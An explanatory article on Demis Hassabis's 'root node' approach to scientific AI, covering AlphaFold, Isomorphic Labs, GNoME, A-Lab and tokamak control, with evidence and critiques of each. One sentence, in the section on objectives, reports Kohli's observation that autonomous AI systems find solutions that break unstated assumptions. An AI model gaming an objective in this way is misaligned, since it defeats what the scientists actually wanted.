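# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind's "root node" strategy for scientific AI

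## What is a "root node" problem, and how does Hassabis choose one?

The British AI researcher Demis Hassabis calls a scientific problem a "root node" if solving it would open entire new branches of research. Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and ran it until August 2026. He is now its chair, chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, and head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. His standard example is protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold system largely solved this problem in 2020. Hassabis has argued since at least 2019 that AI should be used on root node problems.

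### From games to science

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a neuroscientist before he started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalls the two steps of their business plan as "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". The first step meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and "everything else" meant the big questions of science and medicine. Google bought the company in 2014, for a reported $600 million according to IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* (2021). In *Demis Hassabis*, a September 2019 episode of DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis says he sold because it would speed up the science.

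AGI has no agreed definition, and Hassabis's has become slightly stricter. In 2019 he meant a system that could do pretty much the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) described a system that could do almost any cognitive task at a human level. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview for the journal *Daedalus* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), the definition requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. He also proposes training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, a test that a system could fail even if it could do almost any cognitive task.

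DeepMind began with games because a game is self-contained, a program can play it millions of times without risk, and the score clearly shows how well the program is doing. Its early method was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with a score as the only feedback. It started with Pong, the 1970s bat-and-ball game. The system received about 20,000 raw pixels and was not told where the ball was. For months (Hassabis isn't sure whether it was two or six) it could not win a point, and then it began winning games.

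Hassabis had known about the protein folding problem since he was an undergraduate at Cambridge, where a biologist friend often talked about it over table football, but he didn't think the tools were good enough to solve it until 2016. In March that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul, partly with moves that no human expert would have chosen. A film crew there recorded Hassabis telling David Silver, who led the project, "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding", as Fortune (2020) reported. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he says work on AlphaFold started roughly the day after the team got home.

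### The tree of knowledge

In computer science a tree is a set of points, called nodes, in which every node but one hangs from a single node above it. The exception is the root, and everything else descends from it. Hassabis applies the picture to "the tree of all knowledge" in the *Daedalus* interview: a few problems sit so high in the tree that solving one makes whole branches below it reachable. (Strictly, a tree has one root, so a list of root nodes stretches the term. He means something closer to a bottleneck.)

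Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, prefers the word "bottleneck". In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) defines root nodes as foundational bottlenecks whose removal would set off a cascade of later discoveries. Kohli also requires, as Hassabis does not, that scientists broadly agree traditional methods won't solve the problem within the next decade. This requirement makes sense because if traditional methods would solve a problem in three years anyway, solving it now with AI gains only three years, however many discoveries depend on it.

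The earliest traceable use of the phrase is in the 2019 podcast episode, though Hassabis may well have used it before. He told the presenter, Hannah Fry, that he kept a working list of one to two dozen root node problems, but declined to read it out. The one entry he gave was cheap, clean, abundant energy, whether from fusion, better solar panels and batteries, or room-temperature superconductors. On Google DeepMind's podcast in late 2025, he again named superconductors, batteries and fusion. In the 2026 interview, he listed protein folding first, then fusion, weather systems, material design and fundamental mathematics.

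These entries are different kinds of things. Protein structure prediction is one question, and anyone can check an answer against a laboratory measurement, so it is fairly clear what solving it would mean. Clean energy is a goal with several routes to it, including fusion. Mathematics is an entire discipline, and it is much less clear what solving it would mean.

### Three tests for suitability, and one for impact

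Whether a problem matters is only half of the choice. Hassabis also asks whether AI can do anything with it, and in the *Daedalus* interview he gives three conditions:

1. The problem can be put as a search through an enormous number of combinations, probably too many for brute force.
2. There is enough data to learn a model of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. Ideally there are both.
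3. There is a clear objective function, a number that says how good a candidate answer is and that the system tries to raise or lower.

Hassabis considers impact afterwards, as a separate requirement. He offers the three conditions as tests for "the AI techniques we have today", so a problem that failed them in 1996 could pass in 2016 without having changed.

Go shows how the conditions work together. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Roughly one in a hundred is legal, which gives the figure of 10^170 positions that Hassabis usually quotes. Chess programs of the 1990s, such as IBM's Deep Blue, relied on hand-written rules for judging a position and extensive brute-force calculation. That approach never worked for Go. Every stone is worth the same, so there is no material to count, and strong players judge by pattern and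 feel.

AlphaGo replaced the hand-written rules with learned ones. One neural network, trained on human games and then on games the program played against itself, proposed plausible moves in a given position. Another estimated the chance of winning from there. The search followed only the plausible moves and favoured those that led to better positions. If there were 300 possible moves at each turn, reading ten moves ahead would mean searching about 6 × 10^24 lines of play. Considering only five moves per turn would reduce that to just under ten million, which a computer can manage.

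Go passes all three tests about as well as any problem could. Its search space is vast, its rules provide a perfect simulator that can generate unlimited data, and winning is an undisputed objective.

Proteins also fit this description, though less closely. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis puts the number of possible shapes for an average protein at about 10^300, which is the number for a chain of 300 links if each link could sit in ten positions. A computer that had tested a billion billion shapes every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them, yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. DeepMind (2020) cites this contrast, known as Levinthal's paradox. It shows a limit of the first test, because the size of a search space can rule out brute force but is little guide to how hard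 the problem is for a method that can exploit some regularity, as physics evidently does.

It was less clear that there was enough data. After decades of laboratory work, biologists had published about 150,000 protein structures, compared with some 200 million known proteins, and there was no equivalent of self-play to make up the shortfall. Hassabis calls the data "just about enough", and says most people at the time thought the field was 10 or 20 years short of the data and algorithms it needed. The second test is useful, but answering it required a judgement about DeepMind's own methods, and two competent people could have reached opposite answers in 2016.

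The analogy with Go is loosest for the third condition. Hassabis describes the objective as minimising free energy, on the view that a protein settles into its lowest-energy shape. Kohli instead describes it as atomic-level accuracy, which measures how close a prediction comes to the shape found in the laboratory. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) also uses accuracy to set the threshold of usefulness, at an average error below one ångström, about the width of an atom. Accuracy is also closer to how AlphaFold 2 learned, since its training rewarded agreement with known structures. The finished network produces a shape more or less directly, refining it over a few passes, whereas AlphaGo compares many candidate lines of play. AlphaFold 2 shares with AlphaGo the idea of a learned model that makes an impossible enumeration unnecessary, but much of the machinery is different.

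### Why nature might be learnable

The approach worked for a board game and for a molecule, and Hassabis wants to know how far it goes. In his Nobel lecture he offered a conjecture that he knew to be provocative: a learning algorithm on an ordinary (non-quantum) computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He argues for it most fully in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025. He says natural things have been through a kind of selection, by evolution for living things, weathering for mountains, and gravity for the orbits of planets. The stable things survived ("survival of the stablest", he calls it), and because stable things are not random, they should have structure that a neural network can find. The network does its heavy computing during training and compresses what it finds into a model, which then narrows each new search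 to the plausible options.

He is open about where this might fail. Factorising large numbers may be beyond it, since no selection process has shaped the numbers and they may contain no pattern to learn. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start produce unrelated results, might also be out of reach. Weather is the textbook chaotic system, but its place on his list of targets is consistent with this limit, because forecasts can be good days ahead even though they are useless months ahead. The flood forecasts that Hassabis and Manyika described in 2024 reach seven days ahead.

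The argument is an attractive explanation of why AlphaFold was possible, since evolution kept proteins that fold reliably and those are the ones in the database. It has much less support as a general claim about nature. A stable pattern may still be too complex to learn from the available data, and the successes Hassabis cites come from problems DeepMind picked because they looked learnable. He also connects the conjecture to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. That connection is weak so far, because P versus NP concerns exact answers in the worst case, whereas AlphaFold gives approximate answers for proteins that evolution has already filtered.

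### Important problems and tractable ones

The three tests don't measure a problem's importance, and important problems are no more likely to pass them. Go is the clearest example of an unimportant problem that passes all three, since a program that plays it superbly does nothing for medicine or physics. AlphaGo mattered to science because it proved a method that DeepMind could apply to other problems.

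By contrast, Hassabis says he has been haunted since childhood by the questions of what time, gravity and consciousness are. These would sit near the top of any tree of knowledge, but consciousness has no database of solved examples and no agreed metric for comparing theories. He wants to build AGI and put such questions to it, in effect conceding that the three tests rule them out for now.

The simulated cell, an ambition of his for more than twenty years, falls somewhere in between. A good enough simulation would have enormous benefits, because biologists could run experiments on a computer and use the laboratory to confirm the results. But the objective is harder to state than it was for a single protein, because a living cell does not settle into one lowest-energy shape. Hassabis proposes to start with pairs of molecules, then simulate a pathway of many interactions, and then a yeast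 cell. This divides an unsuitable problem into smaller ones that may each be suitable.

Even a clear objective can be the wrong one. Kohli reports that scientists who work with newer, more autonomous AI systems have to specify problems with extreme precision, because the systems otherwise tend to find solutions that violate unstated assumptions. In most fields it is easy to find a metric that a machine can improve, but finding one that measures what the scientists want is itself a research problem. Hassabis says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science.

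### Can anyone spot a root node in advance?

A root node problem is one whose solution opens new branches, so calling a problem a root node before anyone has solved it is a forecast. There is a respectable argument that such forecasts fail. On the 2025 podcast, Fry quoted the Google DeepMind team behind Genie 3, a system that generates virtual worlds: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was made with that invention in mind." If that is right, the problems that turn out to matter most will often be ones that nobody put on a list, and following curiosity would work better than following a plan.

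Forecasting can still work when a problem is already holding people up, because one can ask them what they are waiting for. Structural biologists, for example, were spending years on single proteins long before AlphaFold existed. Hassabis argues similarly that cheap clean energy would make fresh water widely available, since desalination plants already work but use more energy than poorer countries can afford. An engineer could check those costs today. This seems the most defensible way to call a problem a root node before it is solved, but it only identifies the benefits people can already foresee.

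Thinking in terms of root nodes can also lead people to mistake the first obstacle for the only one. In 2019 Hassabis said that solving energy would solve water access "almost straight away", but a minute later he acknowledged that desalination might need improving too. Most bottlenecks probably involve more than one obstacle when examined closely. Outsiders can judge his record as a forecaster only on the handful of problems he has named in public. Without the full list from 2019, they can't work out how many of his candidates produced no results.

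## Did AlphaFold open new branches of biology and medicine?

Of the problems on Hassabis's list, only protein structure prediction was solved long enough ago to test his forecast. Biologists have had AlphaFold 2's predictions since 2021, and two research teams have tried to measure the effect of those predictions. Medicine moves more slowly, and most of the evidence there is about one company, Isomorphic Labs.

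### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

Reading a protein's sequence is cheap because it follows directly from DNA, but finding its shape in a laboratory is expensive. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and infer the shape from the resulting pattern. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) estimate that finding one structure costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years.

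The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, tests whether computers can determine protein structures without laboratory experiments. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the share of amino acids in the right place. The assessors treat a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. Up to 2016 the winners rarely averaged above 40. The first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018. DeepMind then replaced that design with AlphaFold 2, which scored almost 90 in 2020.

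*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the new design. The program first searches databases for related sequences, such as the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table. This table holds clues about the protein's shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier is more likely to survive if the other has shrunk, so the two tend to change together across many species, even when far apart on the chain. Researchers were already using such correlations by about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, a review of the field.

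AlphaFold 2 also keeps a second table, with a cell for every pair of amino acids, which records how the two might sit relative to each other. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 blocks of the network. Correlations among the sequences update the pairs, and the pairs influence how the network processes the sequences in the next block. Earlier systems passed information from sequences to pairs only once. The network also updates the pairs in triangles, because the distances among any three amino acids have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be 20 apart.

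The last stage turns the pair table into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate, rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates them into position. The chain can break along the way, which lets the network adjust every part at once. The network then repeats the whole process several times, starting each time from the previous result. The correct shape emerged early for one protein in the 2020 contest, but for another, the coronavirus protein Orf8, the network changed its prediction several times and needed nearly its full depth.

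AlphaFold outputs 3D coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, plus a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score matters almost as much as the shape because a biologist with no laboratory structure for comparison needs to know which parts to trust. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the confidence score and actual accuracy across 10,795 protein chains.

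The team also partly made up for the shortage of data. They used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on those and the laboratory structures. This improved accuracy considerably, though the system did well without it.

At the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* records that David Baker's group was the runner-up in the overall ranking. The contest measured compact sections of proteins. On 3,144 whole chains that laboratories published later, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. That is still very accurate, but a whole chain leaves more room for mistakes in how the sections pack together.

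### The database, AlphaFold 3 and the Nobel Prize

In July 2021, DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, opened a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins, though it could have charged for each prediction. By July 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein. It leaves out viral proteins, for safety reasons according to Hill and Stein.

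Hassabis says a prediction takes about 10 seconds. At that rate, 200 million predictions take 2 billion seconds of computing, or about a year on 63 processors. The actual total was probably higher, because long proteins take longer and the search for related sequences adds time, but it was small for a company of Google's size. Determining the same structures in laboratories, at $100,000 each, would have cost $20 trillion. Nobody would have paid that, and most of the 200 million are proteins whose structures no researcher was waiting for.

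AlphaFold 2 gives a static picture of a protein, usually on its own, but proteins work by interacting with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with other proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Its final stage, unlike AlphaFold 2's, starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step, as image generators do with pixels. AlphaFold 3 handles these interactions in pairs, which is the first stage of the simulated cell that Hassabis and Manyika discuss.

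In October 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. The prize came unusually early, less than four years after CASP14, so it is better evidence that AlphaFold solved protein structure prediction than that it opened new branches of biology and medicine.

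### Counting users and measuring effects

DeepMind and Hassabis usually cite figures on AlphaFold's use. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that more than 3 million researchers had used it. Google DeepMind (2025) counts over 200,000 papers that used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods.

The second number, 200,000, matches an estimate by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, who followed chains of citations from the main AlphaFold papers. They found about 41,000 papers that cite those directly, and 68% of these, or roughly 28,000, cite them for their methods. Most of the 200,000 must therefore cite AlphaFold only indirectly, through other papers. They warn that their measure indicates exposure to the technology more than regular use of it.

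The Innovation Growth Lab's study also estimates AlphaFold 2's effects on research. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than comparable structural biologists, and these structures tended to be less like those already known. They published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but the researchers themselves showed no such gain. Google DeepMind commissioned and supported the study, though the lab describes it as independent. The bigger problem is that good laboratories may adopt good tools sooner, and the study can't rule out that this explains the differences.

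Hill and Stein avoid much of that problem by comparing proteins instead of people. They took 546,646 well-catalogued proteins, of which about 8% had a laboratory structure before July 2021. A prediction added little for those proteins, but it often gave researchers their first detailed look at the others. If missing structures had been holding biologists back, research on the unsolved proteins should have sped up relative to research on the solved ones.

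It did. Hill and Stein found that after 2021, papers on proteins whose structures had previously been unsolved rose by 16–25% relative to papers on solved ones, and by 35–40% in 2024 alone. The count excludes papers whose main result is a structure. The two sets of proteins had followed similar trends before AlphaFold, and by 2024 papers on the unsolved set were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a loosely similar one had a structure, the increase shrank to 7–17%.

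This is good evidence that a lack of protein structures was holding research back. It is weaker evidence that research grew overall, because a relative rise can come partly from scientists moving away from proteins they would otherwise have studied. Hill and Stein compare AlphaFold to a floodlight, which seems about right, since biologists spread out into neglected parts of an existing field.

Hill and Stein's other main result is that laboratories as a whole deposited new structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold as before. This result and the 45–49% figure can both be true if the most productive laboratories were also the most eager to adopt AlphaFold, a pattern Hill and Stein say Yu found in separate work. In that case, much of the 45–49% would reflect which laboratories used AlphaFold rather than its effect on them.

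Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions pointed to a complex of three sperm proteins. One of these, Tmem81, had no known role in reproduction, and no one had determined its structure experimentally. The team tested the prediction in experiments and published the result in 2024.

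The nuclear pore complex is a gateway in the wall of the cell's nucleus, built from about 1,000 protein pieces of some 30 kinds. In 2022 Mosalaganti and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had built a nearly complete model of the human pore's scaffold by fitting AlphaFold's predictions of the parts into electron-microscope images of the whole. The images were too coarse to show the parts in detail, and AlphaFold couldn't assemble the pore by itself.

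In both cases, AlphaFold helped answer a question biologists had been asking for years. That is valuable, but more modest than opening a new branch of research.

### Why laboratories still do experiments

Laboratories are not doing fewer experiments since AlphaFold, which suggests that it has not made them redundant. Some of this may be habit, since people with rare skills like to use them. But leading journals still publish the results at the same rate, and structural biologists give good reasons for continuing.

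Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), whose work Hill and Stein summarise, compared about 100 predictions with experimental structures and found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. They recommend treating a prediction as a hypothesis to test. Such an error might not matter to someone working out roughly what a protein does, but it could ruin a drug design if it falls where the drug should bind.

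Proteins also move. AlphaFold 2 typically predicts a default shape, while biologists often want the shape a protein takes when it is attached to a particular drug or sitting in a membrane. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and for these AlphaFold can at best report low confidence. AlphaFold 2 also handles mutations poorly. Changing one amino acid can wreck a protein and cause a disease, but it barely alters the table of related sequences, so AlphaFold 2 tends to return nearly the same shape as before.

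Experimenters have used AlphaFold's predictions to help determine protein structures. Crystallographers can interpret X-ray data much more easily if they start from a similar known structure, but proteins with no close relative in the archive used to lack one. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the proteins in this group that crystallographers solved from a starting structure.

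### Isomorphic Labs and the rest of drug discovery

The forecasts for medicine were as bold as those for biology. When AlphaFold 2 appeared, Andrei Lupas, a CASP14 assessor, said, "This will change medicine." Hill and Stein looked for early signs of that change in a public database of laboratory tests of whether candidate molecules bind to proteins. They found no increase in tests on the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests private, so they could have missed a modest rise.

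The explanation may be that a structure is useful to a drug designer only when someone already knows what the protein does in a disease. For the HIV drug saquinavir, researchers first established that the virus couldn't replicate without a certain enzyme. They then published the enzyme's structure in 1989, designed molecules to fit its binding site, and tested them in animals and people. Saquinavir was approved in 1995, which was exceptionally fast, since 10 to 15 years is typical. A shortage of suitable targets doesn't seem to be the explanation, since Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on up to 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%.

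Hassabis agrees that structure is "only one small part" of the process. He set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to model other parts, especially how a drug molecule interacts with its target. Its current system, IsoDDE, estimates where and how tightly a molecule will bind, and can find pockets that are hidden when the protein is on its own. On the molecules least like its training data, it placed the drug correctly about half the time, against about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on more familiar molecules. These figures come from the company's own technical report, and the system is proprietary. Even if they are accurate, IsoDDE misplaces about half of the hardest molecules, so chemists still have to make and test them.

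Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion from investors, with $600 million in 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. Eli Lilly and Novartis became partners in 2024, paying $45 million and $37.5 million upfront, and Johnson & Johnson followed in January 2026. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that MSD agreed in November to combine its data with Isomorphic's engine for cancer research. Isomorphic's drug programmes grew from about 17 at the start of 2026 to more than 20 by November. The upfront payments are tiny compared with the investment, and most of what the drug companies have promised depends on results.

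Isomorphic Labs has been less impressive at meeting its dates for clinical trials. In 2025 Hassabis said that the company would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he changed the date to the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). By May he had told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant preclinical tests, which precede human trials, according to Quartz (2026). In November he declined to give a new date, but said regulatory submissions were on track and promised more news in 2027, according to Dina's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (2026).

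By early December 2026 Isomorphic had not named its first trial candidate or announced a first human dose, so it looks likely to miss the second date as well. Delays of a year or two are ordinary in drug development, and these are only weak evidence against the science, though they are a better reason to discount Hassabis's timelines. Rivals such as Insilico already had candidates in human trials at the start of the year, but no regulator has approved an AI-designed drug.

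### Is testing the real bottleneck?

Even if the models become as good as Isomorphic hopes, researchers will still have to test each drug in people and wait for the results. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, told Fortune (2026) that AI might eventually take five years off discovery but could not bypass human safety trials. Hill and Stein likewise call trials a formidable bottleneck, and doubt that even vast improvements earlier in drug development guarantee large gains in health soon.

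The US Food and Drug Administration's figures for each trial phase, listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, support them. About 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, which tests safety and dose. About 33% of those get through Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25–30% of the drugs that pass Phase 2 get through Phase 3, the large comparative trials. At these rates, 6–7% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, which take between two and seven years. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he wants a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year", but 200 new candidates a year would yield about a dozen approvals at these rates.

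Part of Isomorphic's reply is Hassabis's argument that searching for drug candidates on a computer is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than searching in a laboratory. This would make candidates cheaper and more plentiful, but it wouldn't shorten clinical trials.

Fortune (2025) reported that the company also aims for medicines with a higher chance of success, which directly addresses the objection. If better design doubled the Phase 2 pass rate, twice as many drugs would get through trials, even if no trial ran faster. But many drugs fail in Phase 2 because the protein they target doesn't matter enough in the disease, and a molecule that fits that protein perfectly would still fail. Isomorphic Labs (2026) seems aware of this, since it plans to spend part of the new money on disease biology and its own clinical development infrastructure.

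Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose, so a first trial won't settle whether Isomorphic's designs work better in patients. If the company gives a drug to its first volunteers in 2027, the earliest evidence on that question would probably come in 2028 or later.

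## Has the approach worked for materials, fusion and algorithms?

Three other Google DeepMind projects take much the same approach as AlphaFold: GNoME for crystals, a learned controller for fusion plasma, and AlphaEvolve for algorithms. AlphaEvolve's results are the most firmly established, largely because a computer can check most of its answers. GNoME's predictions need laboratory confirmation, and the fusion controller solves only one of the many problems in getting from today's experiments to a power station.

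### GNoME's predicted crystals

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, and chemists have mostly found new ones by varying those they already had. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) automated much of this search. The search space, every repeating arrangement of every combination of elements, is far too large to sample evenly. They started with data on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal properties. Their simulator was density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation from quantum physics for calculating a crystal's energy.

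The objective was stability. A crystal is stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has lower energy. If such a mixture exists, the crystal can lower its energy by breaking down into it. The stable compounds form a boundary that researchers call the convex hull.

GNoME is a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of atoms linked to their neighbours and estimates its energy much faster than DFT can. Other software generated over a billion candidates by modifying known crystals. GNoME filtered out the unpromising ones, DFT checked a selection of the rest, and the results became training data for the next round. The share of GNoME's picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% at the start to over 80% after six rounds.

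Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in the earlier databases. Many of these were unstable compared with other new structures, so only 381,000 ended up on the new hull, about eight times the 48,000 stable crystals known before. When the team rechecked the two- and three-element crystals with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% still came out stable.

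GNoME's predictions are calculations, and a crystal calculated to be stable may be impossible to make. The best evidence that the predictions correspond to real substances is that other researchers independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. But those researchers didn't need GNoME to find them, so the matches support its accuracy without showing that it led anyone to a new material.

### Are the crystals new, and are they useful?

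Two experimental chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), wrote the best-known critique, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They found "scant evidence" of predictions that were at once credible, novel and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's database of stable structures, and matched every one to a known structure. About 42,000 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which would be useless in most products.

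Their main technical objection concerns disorder. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly share the same sites at random, but GNoME's database has a compound containing both in which each element has its own sites. DFT favours such ordered arrangements because it calculates energies at absolute zero and leaves out entropy, which causes atoms to mix at furnace temperatures. A chemist who tried to make the compound would probably get a disordered version of a known structure. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) makes a similar point and cites recent predictions that most GNoME structures are prone to disorder.

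Ten entries is a small sample. If a quarter of the database's entries had new structures, ten random picks would include none of them about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri also accept that a new composition in an old structure can be valuable. They call the underlying approach sound and expect the database to contain some strikingly novel compounds.

Cheetham and Seshadri's point about usefulness is harder to answer. Merchant and colleagues list 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might serve in solid-state batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri argue that the examples in the paper contain elements that would probably make them break down in use. They would not call any of the 384,870 compounds a "material" until someone shows that it does something useful.

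In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared GNoME's crystals with those found by experiment. They sorted 167,500 experimental entries into families of similar structures, then checked how many later crystals belonged to families that existed by 2010. About 61% of later experimental crystals belonged to these families, compared with 36% of a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals. The share was also 36% for theoretical crystals from the Materials Project, so the gap seems to be common to computed crystals.

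This seems to conflict with Cheetham and Seshadri's complaint that GNoME's crystals are too familiar. The conflict may arise partly because the public sample isn't random and over-represents unusual combinations of many elements. Nguyen and colleagues also don't treat distance from known chemistry as a fault. It makes a crystal riskier to try to synthesise, but more interesting if the synthesis works.

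### The robotic laboratory

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a Berkeley team published what looked like its experimental counterpart. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements of the product. Software chooses the recipes, interprets the measurements and proposes a new recipe if the first ones fail. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. The original paper reported making 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help.

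In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They thought two thirds were probably known disordered compounds, which the software had misidentified as the ordered versions in its database. In other cases, a mixture of known substances fit the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

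The Berkeley team replied in January 2026 with a formal correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*), explaining that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive, which makes the corrected success rate 36 out of 57. They count a synthesis as a success if the product is an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. That is a fair test of whether robots can make a compound, but a compound that chemists already knew can pass it. The team therefore still claims that A-Lab made most of its targets, but no longer claims that they were discoveries.

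Only 30% of A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, and 11 of the 17 compounds it never made involved reactions that were too slow. Predicted stability didn't clearly separate the successes from the failures, but all the targets were stable or nearly so, which left little variation to detect. In a furnace, the order in which intermediate compounds form can matter more than the final energy, and GNoME's objective function doesn't account for that order.

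Google DeepMind has since moved into laboratory work itself. In December 2025 it announced an automated materials laboratory in the UK, due to open in 2026, where Gemini would direct robots to make and measure hundreds of materials a day (Google DeepMind, 2025). A-Lab averaged about 21 recipes a day. The new laboratory's targets include superconductors, which carry electricity with no resistance (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 the company said that its Co-Scientist had produced experimentally confirmed results in the synthesis of new materials, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026). Co-Scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that can now plan experiments and run laboratory equipment. After the A-Lab dispute, outside chemists will want to see the X-ray data before they accept that the materials are new.

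### Shaping a fusion plasma

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. It requires a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from their atoms. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold the plasma away from the walls. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes training a controller for TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss university EPFL.

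TCV has 19 control coils, and the controller sets a voltage for each one 10,000 times a second. If each coil had only ten possible voltages, there would be 10^19 combinations at every step. The team trained the controller in a simulator that calculates how the plasma responds to the coils, rather than on data from past experiments. The controller was scored on how close it kept the plasma's current and outline to targets the researchers chose. The team then ran the trained network on the real machine without further tuning.

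In one test, the learned controller kept the plasma's edge within about 0.8 cm of its target on average, in a chamber roughly half a metre wide. It also produced several more exotic shapes, and for a fifth of a second it held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. Engineers could already control ordinary shapes, but they had to design a set of controllers for each new configuration, along with software to estimate the plasma's shape in real time. With the learned controller, they mostly specify the shape they want.

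In a 2023 follow-up with EPFL, DeepMind's Brendan Tracey and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning still had significant disadvantages compared with traditional control, including lower accuracy and slow training for each new task. Their improved version cut shape errors by up to 65% in simulation and trained at least three times faster. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

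In fusion, some plasma shapes hold heat better than others or spread it more safely over the walls. Tall, narrow plasmas perform well but drift up or down within milliseconds unless something corrects them. A tool that lets physicists try new shapes quickly is therefore useful for research.

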